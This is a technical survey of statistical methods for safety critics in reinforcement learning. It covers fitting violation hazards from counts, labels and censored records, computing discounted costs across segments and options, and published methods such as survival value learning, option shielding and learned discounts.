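Some logs don't contain counts. A reviewer may mark a whole drive as acceptable or not, for example, or a sensor may set a flag that stays on for the rest of the shift. With a constant hazard, the probability of a record with no violation is (1 − h)^n, and the probability of a record with at least one is

P(any violation in n steps) = 1 − (1 − h)^n.

Exposure now appears as an exponent, which is awkward for a model that produces one output per state and action. The complementary log-log function, log(−log(1 − p)), turns the exponent into a sum. If p is the probability of any violation in n steps, then

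log(−log(1 − p)) = log n + log(−log(1 − h)).

The network predicts only the last term, log(−log(1 − h)), and the training program adds log n, which statisticians call an offset because its coefficient is fixed at 1 and not learned. For h = 0.02 and n = 50, the network's output is −3.902. Adding log 50 = 3.912 gives 0.010, which converts back to p = 0.636, the same value as 1 − (1 − h)^n. The offset doesn't work with the logistic function most classifiers use, because adding log 50 there multiplies the odds by 50 and gives p = 0.505. The binomial likelihood needs no offset, since it already includes n.

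Suppose that the log of the three walks contained only these labels: no violation in 10 steps, some violation in 40 and some violation in 50. The likelihood is

(1 − h)^10 × [1 − (1 − h)^40] × [1 − (1 − h)^50],

and it is largest at h = 0.050, two and a half times the estimate from the counts. At that hazard, one would expect 2 violations in the 40-step walk and 2.5 in the 50-step walk. The counts make this less plausible, because each walk had only one. The labels cannot, because one violation and five violations produce the same label. The counts are about 3.4 times as probable under a hazard of 0.02 as under 0.05, while the labels are about 1.7 times as probable under 0.05 as under 0.02.

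With only three records, both estimates are imprecise. A rough 95% interval contains every hazard under which the data are at least 15% as probable as under the best fit. This interval is 0.003 to 0.060 for the counts and 0.007 to 0.23 for the labels. Both intervals contain 0.02 and 0.05, so the gap between the estimates is not evidence that labels generally inflate the hazard. If the model is right, both estimates approach the true hazard as records accumulate, but the estimate from labels needs more records to get close.

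Fitting the hazard h to labels that record only whether a violation occurred takes more data than fitting it to counts of violations, especially when the records are long. A label contains less information than a count, where information means how much a record narrows the estimate of h in large samples. At h = 0.02, a label has 91% of the count's information for a 10-step record, 58% for 50 steps, and only 7% for 200, because nearly every 200-step record contains a violation. If every record is labeled "violation", the likelihood keeps rising with h, and the best fit is a hazard of 1.

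### Records that stop at the first violation

Many tasks end at the first violation, and most runs that avoid one end at a time limit. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, deals with such data. *Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (Wang, Li and Reddy, 2017) calls a record right-censored when the observed time is a lower bound on the true time to the event, and describes this as the most common type of censoring in practice. For example, the record of a robot that is still upright at the time limit is right-censored, because its first fall would have come later.

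The standard way to estimate survival from such data, the Kaplan–Meier method, counts each run only while it is under observation. Suppose 100 runs start in the same state. Two end in a fall at the first step, and an operator then stops eight others. Of the 90 that continue, three fall at the second step. The estimated hazard is 2/100 at the first step and 3/90 at the second, so the probability of surviving both is 0.98 × 87/90, or 0.947. Treating the eight stopped runs as safe would give 0.950, and discarding them would give 0.946. The differences are small here but grow as more runs are stopped early.

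The censored likelihood applies the same idea to a model whose hazard depends on the state, the action and the lead time. Writing h(k) for h(k | s, a), each record contributes one of two probabilities:

- for a first violation at step n: [1 − h(1)] × … × [1 − h(n−1)] × h(n)
- for a record that stops after n steps without one: [1 − h(1)] × … × [1 − h(n)]

After taking logarithms, this is again a sum of cross-entropy terms, one for each step. The label is 0 for every safe step and 1 for the step with the violation. Steps after the record ends contribute nothing.

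Censored records have to stay in the training data. *ChronoSRL* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) explains why for agents that try to reach a goal. A model trained only on successful attempts cannot distinguish an action that usually succeeds from one that seldom does but takes the same time when it does. The same applies to violations. Without the censored records, an action that leads to a fall in 1% of runs would look as dangerous as one that does so in half of them if the falls tended to come after 30 steps in both cases.

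If the 40-step and 50-step walks had ended at their first violation, the censored likelihood with a constant hazard would be h^2 (1 − h)^98, which is maximized at h = 0.02, as before. We would then know from the record lengths when each first violation happened, which the labels did not show. A walk that ended in a violation at step 40, for example, must have had 39 safe steps before it. The any-violation formula would be wrong for these records because it assumes that n was fixed in advance. It would give a hazard of 0.050 for the three walks. If every run continued until the robot fell, the formula would give a hazard of 1, however long the runs lasted.

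### Hazards for reaching a goal

Most published reinforcement learning methods that use the censored likelihood predict when an agent will reach a goal. *SVL* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Schramm and colleagues, 2026) introduces survival value learning, in which the event is reaching a goal, such as a target position, and an attempt that runs out of time is censored. The method fits the hazard with the likelihood above and calculates a state's value from the resulting survival curve. It avoids bootstrapping because bootstrapping can make learning slow and unstable on long tasks. On benchmarks with fixed data sets, SVL guided hierarchical policies, which choose intermediate goals on the way to the final one. It matched or beat strong methods, both bootstrapped and not, and did especially well on long, complex tasks.

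SVL can treat any state an agent passed through as a goal after the fact, so one trajectory yields many examples of reaching a goal. A safety critic lacks this source of data because a safe run can't be relabeled as a fall. SVL also assumes that the time at which a record stops is independent of when the agent would have reached the goal. The paper excludes endings such as catastrophic failures from this assumption and leaves them to future work.

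In *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026) extend the method to agents that learn as they act. Their hazard depends on the action as well as the state, as it would in a safety critic. Predicting only the first arrival encouraged reckless behaviour, such as a simulated humanoid lunging at its target and falling over when it got there, so they redefined the event as staying at the goal for several consecutive steps. On manipulation tasks, the resulting method, SRL, matched contrastive reinforcement learning, which trains a critic to tell the states an agent will reach from those it won't. On long locomotion tasks that require stability, SRL did two to eight times better. The paper acknowledges that the hazard strictly describes the policy that collected the data, but SRL still trains on replayed records, as is common practice. The good results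 suggest that this mismatch is tolerable in these tasks. But the experiments measured success at reaching and holding goals, not calibration, so they don't show how far the mismatch would shift a predicted probability of violation.

A hazard for the first event also does not count repeats. Bohlinger and Peters keep SRL's hazard and add a second output, the probability that the agent is near the goal at each future step, whether or not it has been there before. They train this output by cross-entropy on each of up to 1,000 future steps. The combined method learned faster than SRL and the contrastive methods on seven simulated navigation and walking tasks. A safety critic could use the hazard to estimate the chance of a first violation and the second output to estimate the expected number of violations, including repeats. Nobody appears to have tried this with costs.

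*ACRO* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a survival critic to supervise a robot running a fixed policy that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. ACRO estimates the robot's chance of finishing its task in time and, when that chance looks low, moves the robot back along its path to a more promising position to try again. The critic predicts a completion rate λ that is constant within each of several time intervals. For a record of length d, the loss is the integral of λ over the record, minus log λ(d) if the robot finished the task. With a single constant rate, this loss is smallest when λ equals completions divided by total time, the continuous-time counterpart of violations divided by steps.

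ACRO still uses some bootstrapping. An additional term pulls the prediction for an action toward the prediction for the next observed state, with the horizon shortened by the elapsed time. A safety critic could combine likelihood fitting and bootstrapping in the same way.

With 1,200 or so training runs for each simulated benchmark, ACRO raised task success from 49.6% to 60.0% on one benchmark and from 60.7% to 68.0% on the other. On a real robot, it completed 39 of 60 trials, compared with 26 for the policy alone. These results are weak evidence about whether the critic's probabilities were right, because Lee and colleagues train a separate classifier on the critic's recent outputs to decide when to intervene. They set its threshold so that about 20% of runs that would have succeeded raise an alarm, and this step can compensate for a critic whose outputs are all too high or too low. They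 also measure how well the critic's scores rank runs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The critic scored about 0.9 even with only 96 training runs, but this doesn't show that its probabilities were right either, since halving all of them would leave the ranking unchanged.

### Learning per-step safety from labels on segments

Two methods fit per-step probabilities directly to safety labels. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) addresses tasks where nobody has written down a cost function. An evaluator watches a run and marks each segment as unsafe if it contains any unsafe state. The probability of a "safe" label is the product of each step's probability of being safe, which is the any-violation likelihood with a different hazard at each step.

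The RLSF paper reports that this likelihood is hard to use on long segments, because the product approaches zero and the gradients become unstable. If an untrained network assigns each step a safe probability of 0.5, for example, the product over 100 steps is about 8 × 10^(−31). The network then already gives the segment a probability of almost 1 of being unsafe, so an "unsafe" label hardly changes it. RLSF instead copies the segment's label to every step in it and trains an ordinary classifier. This labels every unsafe step correctly but mislabels safe steps in unsafe segments. Enough data should correct these errors if the same steps also occur in safe segments.

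The replacement loss doesn't estimate a hazard. On the three walks, it would label 10 steps safe and 90 unsafe and give an unsafe probability of 0.90, compared with 0.02 from the counts. Chirra and colleagues use the probability only to classify state-action pairs. They assume that each pair is either always safe or always unsafe, and they assign a cost of 1 when the safe probability is below one half. In theory, with enough feedback, the learned cost is never below the true cost, so a policy that meets the budget under the learned cost also meets it under the true one. The learned cost is too high for safe states that appear more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones, such as the stretch of road before a dangerous junction. This error is guaranteed to disappear only when segments are one step long. In several simulated tasks, agents trained with RLSF performed nearly as well as agents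 given the true cost.

*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) keeps the product of per-step factors, each between 0 and 1, as the probability that the run has not yet violated the constraint. It fits the factors by cross-entropy on the labels themselves. For numerical stability, it keeps the logarithm of each factor at or above −7, so no factor can be smaller than about 0.0009. It also adds labels for the early part of a run. If a run is acceptable at step 20 and unacceptable at step 40, the first violation is known only to lie between steps 21 and 40, which statisticians call interval censoring.

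With a constant hazard of 0.02, the probability that a run is labelled safe after 20 steps and unsafe after 40 is 0.98^20 − 0.98^40, or 0.222. Treating the two labels as separate records gives 0.98^20 × (1 − 0.98^40), or 0.370, because it counts the first 20 steps twice. TraCeS's loss scores each labelled part of a run separately, so it also counts shared steps more than once when the parts overlap. The estimate can still converge to the right answer with enough data, but the labels appear to contain more evidence than they do.

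Across 12 simulated tasks, TraCeS learned policies that satisfied constraints whose costs and thresholds it never saw, and it was competitive with methods that knew some or all of them. Low and colleagues say that their factors are signals for control and do not necessarily recover the hidden cost. A step inside an unacceptable run can have a factor close to 1 if similar steps are common in acceptable runs. TraCeS and RLSF replace the cost signal, but they assess steps that have already happened, so the policy still needs a separate way to predict future costs, such as a regression critic.

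### Classifying survival over a horizon

A simpler alternative is to train a classifier to predict whether the agent will survive the next H steps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) does this for a simulated four-legged robot. A state's label is 1 if the robot doesn't fall within the next H steps and 0 if it does. The critic then adjusts the policy's actions to keep the predicted safety from dropping. Under action noise, pushes and rough terrain, the robot failed less often than robots trained with standard methods.

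This design predicts something operators want to know, and it needs no assumption about how danger varies between now and step H. It also avoids multiplying many per-step predictions, which can compound a consistent error. For example, if the true hazard is 0.02 per step and a model always predicts 0.015, the predicted chance of surviving 200 steps is 4.9%, but the true chance is 1.8%.

However, the classifier only predicts failures over one horizon. If operators want predictions for both 20 and 100 steps, they need another classifier or another output, and the two predictions may be inconsistent. Ju and colleagues found that longer horizons gave earlier warning of failures but were harder to train for and could make the robot too cautious. The label also doesn't record when a failure happens, so with H = 50, a fall at step 2 gets the same label as a fall at step 49. Ju and colleagues partly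 correct for this by giving less weight to examples with later falls. If a run hits a time limit after 30 safe steps, the correct label for H = 50 is unknown, so developers have to discard the example or guess. With the censored likelihood, they could use the 30 safe steps without assuming anything about the other 20.

Ju and colleagues also select their training data in a way that changes the meaning of the output. They store safe and unsafe examples separately and draw a fixed share of each training batch from each store, so that falls don't vanish from the data as the robot improves. They expect this to help maintain calibration. It may preserve what the critic has learned about how falls happen, but by itself it shifts the predicted probabilities. If unsafe examples make up 2% of the recorded data but half of each batch, the predicted odds of failure rise by a factor of 49, and a state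 with a true failure probability of 0.10 gets a prediction of about 0.84. Developers would have to correct for this shift before reading the output as a probability. The same applies to a hazard model trained on rebalanced data.

*Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a likelihood-based safety critic. It applies contrastive reinforcement learning to tasks where a fall or collision ends the run. Existing versions learn from the goals an agent reached before failing and ignore how soon it failed, so an action that leads to a goal and then immediately to a fall is rated as highly as one that leads there safely. Safe-CRL corrects this by estimating the *survival mass*, the chance that the agent is still running after a random number of steps. For each training example, the program draws a horizon from a geometric distribution set by γ, checks whether the agent survived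 that long and fits the estimate to that outcome by cross-entropy.

For a constant hazard of 0.02 and γ = 0.99, the survival mass is 0.329. A critic with a stopping target would learn 0.671, and the two sum to exactly 1 because a geometric horizon is equivalent to discounting. Safe-CRL thus estimates the discounted probability of a first violation by likelihood, without bootstrapping. However, γ sets the distribution of the sampled horizons, so a different discount factor requires new training. The method also does not learn a hazard for each step.

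Safe-CRL treats runs that end at the time limit as survivals, even when the sampled horizon extends past the limit. In the same example, the target for a state 50 steps before the limit becomes 0.477 instead of 0.329, so the state looks safer than it would if the task continued. With the paper's settings of γ = 0.99 and 1,000-step episodes, this affects about one in ten sampled horizons in a run that lasts to the end. In nine of twelve simulated navigation and walking tasks, Safe-CRL spent clearly more time at the goal than the contrastive method it extends, and in the other three it spent about as much. That method has no safety term, so the experiment supports adding a survival estimate but doesn't compare learning it by likelihood with learning it by regression.

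Some methods use survival terms without estimating a hazard. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) reduce the reward after each violation as if the run might have ended there. The probability of continuing is e^(−λc), where c is the size of the violation and λ is a setting. With λ = 0.5, a violation of size 1 leaves a 61% chance of continuing. Milosevic and colleagues caution that this imagined ending is not a physical failure. The probability comes from a formula rather than from data, so calibration doesn't apply to it.

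### Learning from counts

The clearest published argument for training on counts comes from research on language models. A process reward model scores each step of a written solution by how likely it is to lead to a correct answer. To get training data, developers have a language model complete the solution N times from a given step, count the number K that succeed, and usually train on the ratio K/N. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), Li, Huang and colleagues object that this treats a noisy estimate as the truth, and they fit the count instead. Their model, BetaPRM, predicts a success probability and how reliable that prediction is. It uses the beta-binomial likelihood, a version of the binomial in which the success probability itself is uncertain.

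The same argument applies to safety, where 0 violations in 10 steps and 0 in 1,000 have the same ratio. BetaPRM's experiments don't test that difference, though, because N was 16 for every example. When N is fixed, cross-entropy on the ratio is the binomial loss divided by 16, so both give the same best prediction. BetaPRM chose the best of 16 solutions more accurately than the standard model, by 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points on average depending on the underlying language model. That improvement must therefore come from the beta-binomial's extra measure of reliability and how the system uses it. Part of the gain may come from the selection rule, which penalises solutions with many uncertain steps.

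No published safety critic is known to fit violation counts with a binomial likelihood over exposure. The approach follows from standard statistics but has not been tested. The results for goals and written solutions come from settings where the event of interest is common or easy to produce, and violations may be neither. To estimate a single hazard of 0.0001 with a relative standard error of 10%, a developer needs about 100 violations, which takes roughly a million steps under the same conditions. A network can pool data from similar states, but this helps only if their hazards are also similar.

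## Computing multi-step cost from hazards

A fitted hazard covers one step, but a budget limits the total cost over many steps. Once a model predicts a hazard for every future step, calculating the total requires only arithmetic, not bootstrapping or further training.

### A constant hazard

Suppose every step has the same hazard h and the episode continues after a violation. Each step then has an expected cost of h, and discounting multiplies the second step's cost by γ, the third's by γ², and so on. The discounted cost of n steps is

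D = h (1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(n−1)).

Multiplying D by γ moves every term one place along. Subtracting γD from D therefore cancels everything except the first term of D and the last term of γD, which leaves D − γD = h(1 − γ^n), and so

D = h (1 − γ^n) / (1 − γ).

If the first violation ends the episode, a step can add cost only when all earlier steps were safe. For the k-th step, that has probability (1 − h)^(k−1). Each term is now γ(1 − h) times the one before it, and the same subtraction gives

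F = h (1 − (γ(1 − h))^n) / (1 − γ(1 − h)).

As n grows, the powers shrink to zero, so D approaches h/(1 − γ) and F approaches h/(1 − γ(1 − h)). For h = 0.02 and γ = 0.99, these limits are 2.0 and 0.671, the values at which regression critics with additive and stopping targets, respectively, would settle. F approaches its limit faster, so a hazard model that predicts 100 steps ahead captures 95% of the limit for F (0.639) but only 63% for D (1.27).

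The same formulas apply to other discount factors. At γ = 0.95, they give limits of 0.40 and 0.290.

### Hazards that change from step to step

When danger varies, D and F need different inputs. Let p(k) be the probability of a violation at step k, whatever happened before, and h(k) the probability of one given that no violation has occurred yet. Then

D = p(1) + γ p(2) + γ² p(3) + …

F = h(1) + γ (1 − h(1)) h(2) + γ² (1 − h(1)) (1 − h(2)) h(3) + …

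F is easiest to calculate backward from the last step. The calculation starts with F = 0 and, at each step, replaces F with h(k) + γ(1 − h(k))F. For three steps with hazards 0.01, 0.02 and 0.10 and γ = 0.99, F goes from 0.100 to 0.117 to 0.125. This update has the same form as the stopping target in regression, except that the value for the next step comes from later hazards rather than the critic's prediction.

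If steps are independent, p(k) and h(k) are equal. If they aren't, confusing the two can cause large errors. In the earlier example, one run in 50 violates the constraint at all 50 steps and the other runs are safe. Here p(k) is 0.02 at every step, but h(k) is 0.02 at the first step and zero afterward, because a run that is safe at the first step stays safe. The correct probability of any violation is 0.02. Subtracting the product of the factors 1 − p(k) from 1 would give 0.636, about 32 times too high. Using h(k) in place of p(k) in the discounted sum would underestimate the cost, giving 0.02 instead of 0.790.

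Neither regression nor the formula for D requires independence. The formula for F doesn't require it either, as long as each h(k) is conditional on no earlier violation. Independence matters when a developer computes a survival probability from the p(k) alone. The lead-time hazards from the previous section are conditional, so they give F and the survival probability directly, but they do not determine D in tasks that continue after a violation.

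If the hazard depends on random states, calculating D requires only the average hazard at each step, whereas a survival probability has to be calculated for each possible run and then averaged.

### Joining segments

The terms of the discounted sum can be split at any step. Those after the first n all contain a factor of γ^n, so

cost return = discounted cost of the first n steps + γ^n × expected cost return from the state reached.

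Suppose a robot crosses a dry floor for 20 steps with a hazard of 0.005 per step, then a wet floor for 30 steps with a hazard of 0.03 per step. With γ = 0.99, the discounted cost of the dry floor is 0.005 × (1 − 0.99^20)/0.01 = 0.091. The discounted cost of the wet floor, measured from its own start, is 0.03 × (1 − 0.99^30)/0.01 = 0.781. The robot reaches the wet floor after 20 steps, so that cost is multiplied by 0.99^20 = 0.818, and the total for the route is 0.091 + 0.818 × 0.781 = 0.730.

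Other quantities join by different rules. The last two rows of the table assume that the hazards are conditional on no earlier violation.

| Quantity | Dry floor | Wet floor | Whole route | How to join them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of violations | 0.100 | 0.900 | 1.000 | add |
| Discounted expected number | 0.091 | 0.781 | 0.730 | dry + 0.818 × wet |
| Probability of any violation | 0.095 | 0.599 | 0.637 | 1 − 0.905 × 0.401 |
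| Discounted probability of the first violation | 0.087 | 0.532 | 0.480 | dry + 0.740 × wet |

In the third row, 0.905 and 0.401 are the probabilities of surviving the dry and wet floors. In the fourth, 0.740 is γ^20 times the probability of surviving the dry floor, because the wet floor adds to the cost only if the robot reaches it without falling.

This route has the same expected number of violations as 50 steps at a hazard of 0.02, and almost the same probability of any violation (0.637 against 0.636). Its discounted cost is lower, 0.730 against 0.790, because most of the danger comes late. If the robot crossed the wet floor first, the discounted cost would rise to 0.848, but the probability of a violation would stay at 0.637. Training an agent on discounted cost therefore favors postponing danger, even when this makes the route no safer.

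The value at the join can also come from a regression critic. If a hazard model covers the first 20 steps and a critic predicts a cost return of 1.5 from there, the total is 0.091 + 0.818 × 1.5 = 1.318. Any error in the critic's prediction is also multiplied by 0.818.

### Actions held for several steps

Many agents don't make a new decision at every step. In *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train a high-level policy that gives each robot a new target position every τ steps, while a low-level controller steers it. The discount factor between decisions is γ^τ, which is 0.904 for γ = 0.99 and τ = 10. Guo and colleagues apply this discount to reward, since their low-level controller enforces safety geometrically, but the same rule holds for cost.

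With a hazard of 0.02 and a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a 10-step action has a discounted cost of 0.191. Repeating such actions forever gives 0.191/(1 − 0.904) = 2.0, the same as the total computed step by step. Applying the 0.99 discount once per action instead of once per step would give 19.1. Adding up the costs within each action without discounting them is a smaller mistake, which makes the total 4.6% too high for 10-step actions and 27% too high for 50-step actions.

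*Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses a high-level policy that sets a new subgoal every k steps, but it limits the undiscounted cost of the episode, so the costs of successive segments can be added directly.

### Options with random duration

An option is a sub-policy that runs until a stopping condition ends it, such as "drive to the next junction". Its duration T is usually random, and the effective discount is then the average of γ^T, not γ raised to the average duration. If an option lasts either 10 or 90 steps with equal probability, the average of 0.99^T is 0.655, but 0.99^50 is 0.605. If the hazard is h at every step while the option runs, its discounted cost is

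h (1 − E[γ^T]) / (1 − γ),

where E[γ^T] is that average. For h = 0.02, this gives 0.691, compared with 0.790 for an option that always lasts 50 steps.

The duration may also be related to where the option ends. Suppose the 10-step runs end on ice, where the expected cost return is 2, and the 90-step runs end on dry ground, where it is 0. The expected discounted cost after the option is then 0.5 × 0.904 × 2 = 0.904. Multiplying the average discount by the average cost return would give only 0.655, which is too low because the dangerous endings come early and are discounted less.

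Silver and Ciosek (2012), in *Compositional Planning Using Optimal Option Models*, handle this with a pair of quantities for each option. R lists the expected discounted reward collected during the option from each starting state. P is a matrix that gives, for each start and end state, the probability of ending there, with every run weighted by γ^T. Running one option after another gives

R = R₁ + P₁R₂ and P = P₁P₂.

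The result is a model of a longer option, so a planner can combine it again. The algebra is the same for cost as for reward. For example, combining an option's model with itself in ten rounds, doubling its length each time, gives the expected cost of running the option 1,024 times in a row. Silver and Ciosek used the method to plan routes and to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving stacked discs. Those experiments assume a known model of the environment and don't include a safety constraint.

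### Probabilistic Option Shielding

Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, estimate the probability that an entire option will be safe. They build on an earlier shield that uses written rules (a logic program) to infer from sensor readings whether the next action is safe. That shield multiplies each action's probability by its probability of being safe, then rescales the results. It evaluates safety only one step ahead, which can be too short a horizon. If each step of an option has a 0.99 chance of being safe, a 30-step option has about a 0.74 chance of being safe throughout.

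Ascari and colleagues' method, POS, defines an option's safety by multiplying the per-step safety probabilities for each way the option might unfold. It correctly averages only after multiplying. Each product is the true probability of avoiding violations only if, given the states and actions, a violation at one step doesn't affect the chance of another. They state this assumption.

Calculating the average directly would require a model of the environment, so POS bootstraps instead. If β is the probability that the option ends in the next state, the training target is

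P(this step is safe) × [β + (1 − β) × predicted safety from the next state].

With a step safety of 0.99, β = 0.1 and a predicted safety of 0.90, the target is 0.99 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.90), or about 0.901. The factor 1 − β acts as a discount, but it comes from the option's stopping rule. If every option ends within some fixed number of steps, no γ is needed and the estimate is an undiscounted probability. POS therefore combines known per-step hazards with regression, rather than fitting hazards by likelihood and summing them analytically.

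The target depends on how an option behaves, but not on which option the agent chooses next. Data collected under any high-level policy therefore remain usable as long as the options don't change. This lets Ascari and colleagues train the critic both before and during learning.

The experiments tested two versions of the critic. The tabular version stores a separate number, initially 0.5, for every combination of map position, time condition and option. The neural version is a small network with one output per option. Because the safety of a long option can be tiny, the network raises the usual logistic output to a fixed power, 4 on one map and 2 on the other, which makes very small values easier to learn. With a power of 4, the input to the logistic function has to be about −3.4 to represent a probability of one in a million, instead of −13.8 without the power.

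The tests used two grid maps in LogiCity, a simulated city. The car has four options, each of which drives it to the next junction in one direction. Pedestrians block the shortest route during school hours. The larger map also has a forbidden military zone, and on the smaller map the car repeats its previous move 30% of the time. The results below are for the neural critic, averaged over ten training runs.

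| Comparison method | Map | Fewer violations, critic trained online | Fewer violations, critic pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options with a Lagrangian penalty | Larger | 83% | near-zero violations |
| Options with a Lagrangian penalty | Smaller | 80% | 99% |
| One-step shield | Smaller | 75% | 98% |

On the larger map, the agent with the one-step shield had few violations but never learned to reach the goal. The online results are the fairer comparison, because the pretrained critic had a separate data-collection phase. The maps of predicted safety look right, with low values near pedestrians and the military zone, but Ascari and colleagues do not compare the predictions with observed frequencies. They also assume correct rules and noise-free sensors, so the rules return 0 or 1 for each step, and multiplying these values gives the correct result whether or not violations are independent.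 The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how well the method would work with uncertain hazards.

### Adding whole cost distributions

Enforcing a limit on expected cost requires only the expected cost of each segment, but limiting the worst outcomes requires the distribution of each segment's cost. *Handling Long and Richly Constrained Tasks through Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Sinha and Varakantham, 2023) introduces CoSHRL, which trains a low-level agent to travel between nearby points and to predict the full distribution of each short trip's undiscounted cost. CoSHRL then searches for a route by growing a tree of randomly chosen waypoints, adding a waypoint only if the CVaR of the cost from the start stays within the limit.

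CoSHRL computes the distribution of a route's cost by convolving the cost distributions of its segments. For each pair of possible segment costs, convolution multiplies their probabilities and adds the product to the probability of their sum. This is correct only if the segments' costs are independent. Suppose two segments each cost 10 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. The expected total is 2 whether or not the costs are independent. The worst 10% of runs average 11 if they are independent, but 20 if both segments always incur their costs together. With a limit of 15 on this average, a search based on convolution would accept the route in both cases, because it would calculate 11 each time.

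In a simulated maze with hazardous areas, CoSHRL reached its goal in nearly every run, while two standard constrained methods almost never did. With cost limits of 4, 7 and 10, its cost exceeded the limit in 4%, 6% and 6% of runs, respectively. The low-level agent needed no retraining when the limit changed, because only the search uses the limit.

Lu and colleagues also made the cost of each hazardous step random and required the average cost of the worst 90%, 50% or 10% of runs to be no more than 10. The observed averages were 8.5, 9.2 and 12.1, so the strictest version exceeded the limit. They attribute this to approximations in the learned distributions, which represent costs with a fixed set of values and cut off the long tail. Dependence between segments could cause an error in the same direction. Even so, only 7% of runs under the strictest version cost more than 10, compared with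 30.5% for a similar planner that ignores cost.

### A discount as a chance of stopping

As the first section explained, discounting by γ is equivalent to ending the episode after each step with probability 1 − γ. In *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, Li, Tang and Azizan (2026) prove a version of this for survival. They want to know the probability that an agent stays safe forever, and their discounted safety value equals the probability that it stays safe until a random stop. For a hazard of 0.02 and γ = 0.99, the discounted value is 0.329, the same as the survival mass in the previous section.

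Without the discount, the equation for a fixed policy sets current safety equal to average safety at the next step, or to zero if the state is already unsafe. Halving every prediction in a solution gives another solution, and training on the equation provides no basis for choosing between them. With the discount, each safe step adds a fixed amount, 1 − γ, so the equation has a single solution.

The solution still differs from the undiscounted probability. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies agents that earn a reward for completing a task, and shows that discounting favours earlier success when episodes can end early. To keep the resulting bias to at most ξ in episodes of up to H steps, γ must be at least (1 − ξ)^(1/H). The same algebra applies to violations, so for 50 steps and a bias of at most 0.01, γ must be at least 0.9998.

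A constant γ also implies that the chance of stopping is the same at every step. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) notes that this may be inaccurate when the chance depends on the state or action, as it does if the agent can fall or crash. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) studies a case where the chance depends on the past, because a human observer becomes more likely to stop the agent as its accumulated cost rises. The discount is then 1 minus the learned probability of being stopped at that accumulated cost. If the stopping rate is constant but unknown, *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) shows that averaging over the possible rates can give a hyperbolic discount, which falls more slowly at long delays than a power of γ.

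In each of these cases, a critic can use the probability of continuing as a discount instead of simulating the stop. *Unifying task specification in reinforcement learning* (2016) lets the discount vary with the state, the action and the next state. It shows that if the discount is random, only its average for that transition affects the expected return. A 3% chance of ending the episode therefore has the same effect on the expected return as multiplying later costs by 0.97.

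### Learned discounts

A variable discount isn't always a measured probability. *AdaGamma* (2026) learns a discount for each state to improve training, and reports better trade-offs between reward and cost in safety-constrained tasks. In their work on stochastic decision horizons, Milosevic and colleagues multiply γ by a factor calculated from the cost. The two methods below instead base the discount on a prediction of death or violation learned from labelled data.

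Nanayakkara (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning For Survival*, replaces γ with the patient's probability of surviving the next hour. The method, RL4S, chooses doses of fluid and vasopressors for patients with sepsis in intensive care. A network first learns the hazard h(s, a), the probability of death within the hour given the patient's state and treatment. A Q-learning algorithm then uses 1 − h(s, a) as its discount, with a reward of 1 when a patient leaves intensive care alive and 0 otherwise:

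Q(s, a) = (1 − h(s, a)) × E[highest Q available in the next state].

Multiplying these factors over a patient's stay gives the probability of surviving it. If the hazard is 0.001 in each of 100 hours, Q is 0.999^100, or about 0.905. The convergence proof requires the hazard to stay above some positive minimum until the patient leaves, because otherwise the factor could be 1 and the equation could again have many solutions.

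RL4S learned from the hourly records of 18,472 patients, of whom 1,828 died. Deaths made up 0.07% of the recorded states, so Nanayakkara oversampled patients who died and picked their final state half the time. This rebalancing raises the predicted hazard, as the previous section explained. Even if Nanayakkara had sampled these patients at their natural rate of about 10%, deaths would have made up roughly 5% of the training examples, some 70 times their true share. A network that learned this average rate would give a typical patient a 29% chance of surviving 24 hours, compared with 98% at the recorded rate. Nanayakkara describes no correction for this, so the Q values probably shouldn't be read as survival probabilities.

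The published comparison wouldn't reveal such an error, because it rescales each method's values to between 0 and 1. On that scale, RL4S clearly separated patients who survived from those who died, while ordinary Q-learning with a reward only at the end assigned a median value above 0.75 to patients in their last 24 hours before death. These results support the claim that RL4S detects danger earlier, but not that its treatments are better. Nanayakkara calls the results preliminary and doesn't claim that the treatments are better. RL4S recommended neither drug nor fluid in 60% of states, while clinicians gave neither in 28%.

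Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, use a learned discount with two target values, γ for a safe state and 0 for a violation. A classifier predicts which applies. This gives the critic a stopping target, which counts no cost after the first violation, so if a violation costs C, the critic's value should never exceed C. They introduced the discount to prevent the critic from overestimating.

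Their shield joins segments in the way described above. Before each action, a learned model of the game simulates 512 short futures. For each one, the shield sums the discounted predicted costs and adds the critic's value for the last state. The printed formula omits the discount on the critic's value, which raises that value by only about 1.4% with γ = 0.999 and futures of 15 steps. A future counts as safe if its total is below γ^29 × C, the discounted cost of a single violation at step 30. If fewer than 99% of the futures are safe, a backup policy takes over.

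This test is sound for the simulated steps, because even one violation would put the total above the threshold. It is less suitable for the critic's value, which is an average over many possible continuations. Since γ^29 is 0.971, a future with no simulated violation fails only if the critic's value is at least 0.971C. If the critic predicts 0.5C, roughly an even chance of a violation, that future still passes as safe.

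In the shooting game Assault, the shield reduced violations during training from 11,726 to 8,579, and the best score rose from 34,753 to 57,504. In the submarine game Seaquest, violations fell from 15,697 to 4,889, but the best score also fell, from 11,400 to 7,040. Each result comes from a single training run. The unshielded agent also had neither the critic nor the backup policy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the learned discount.

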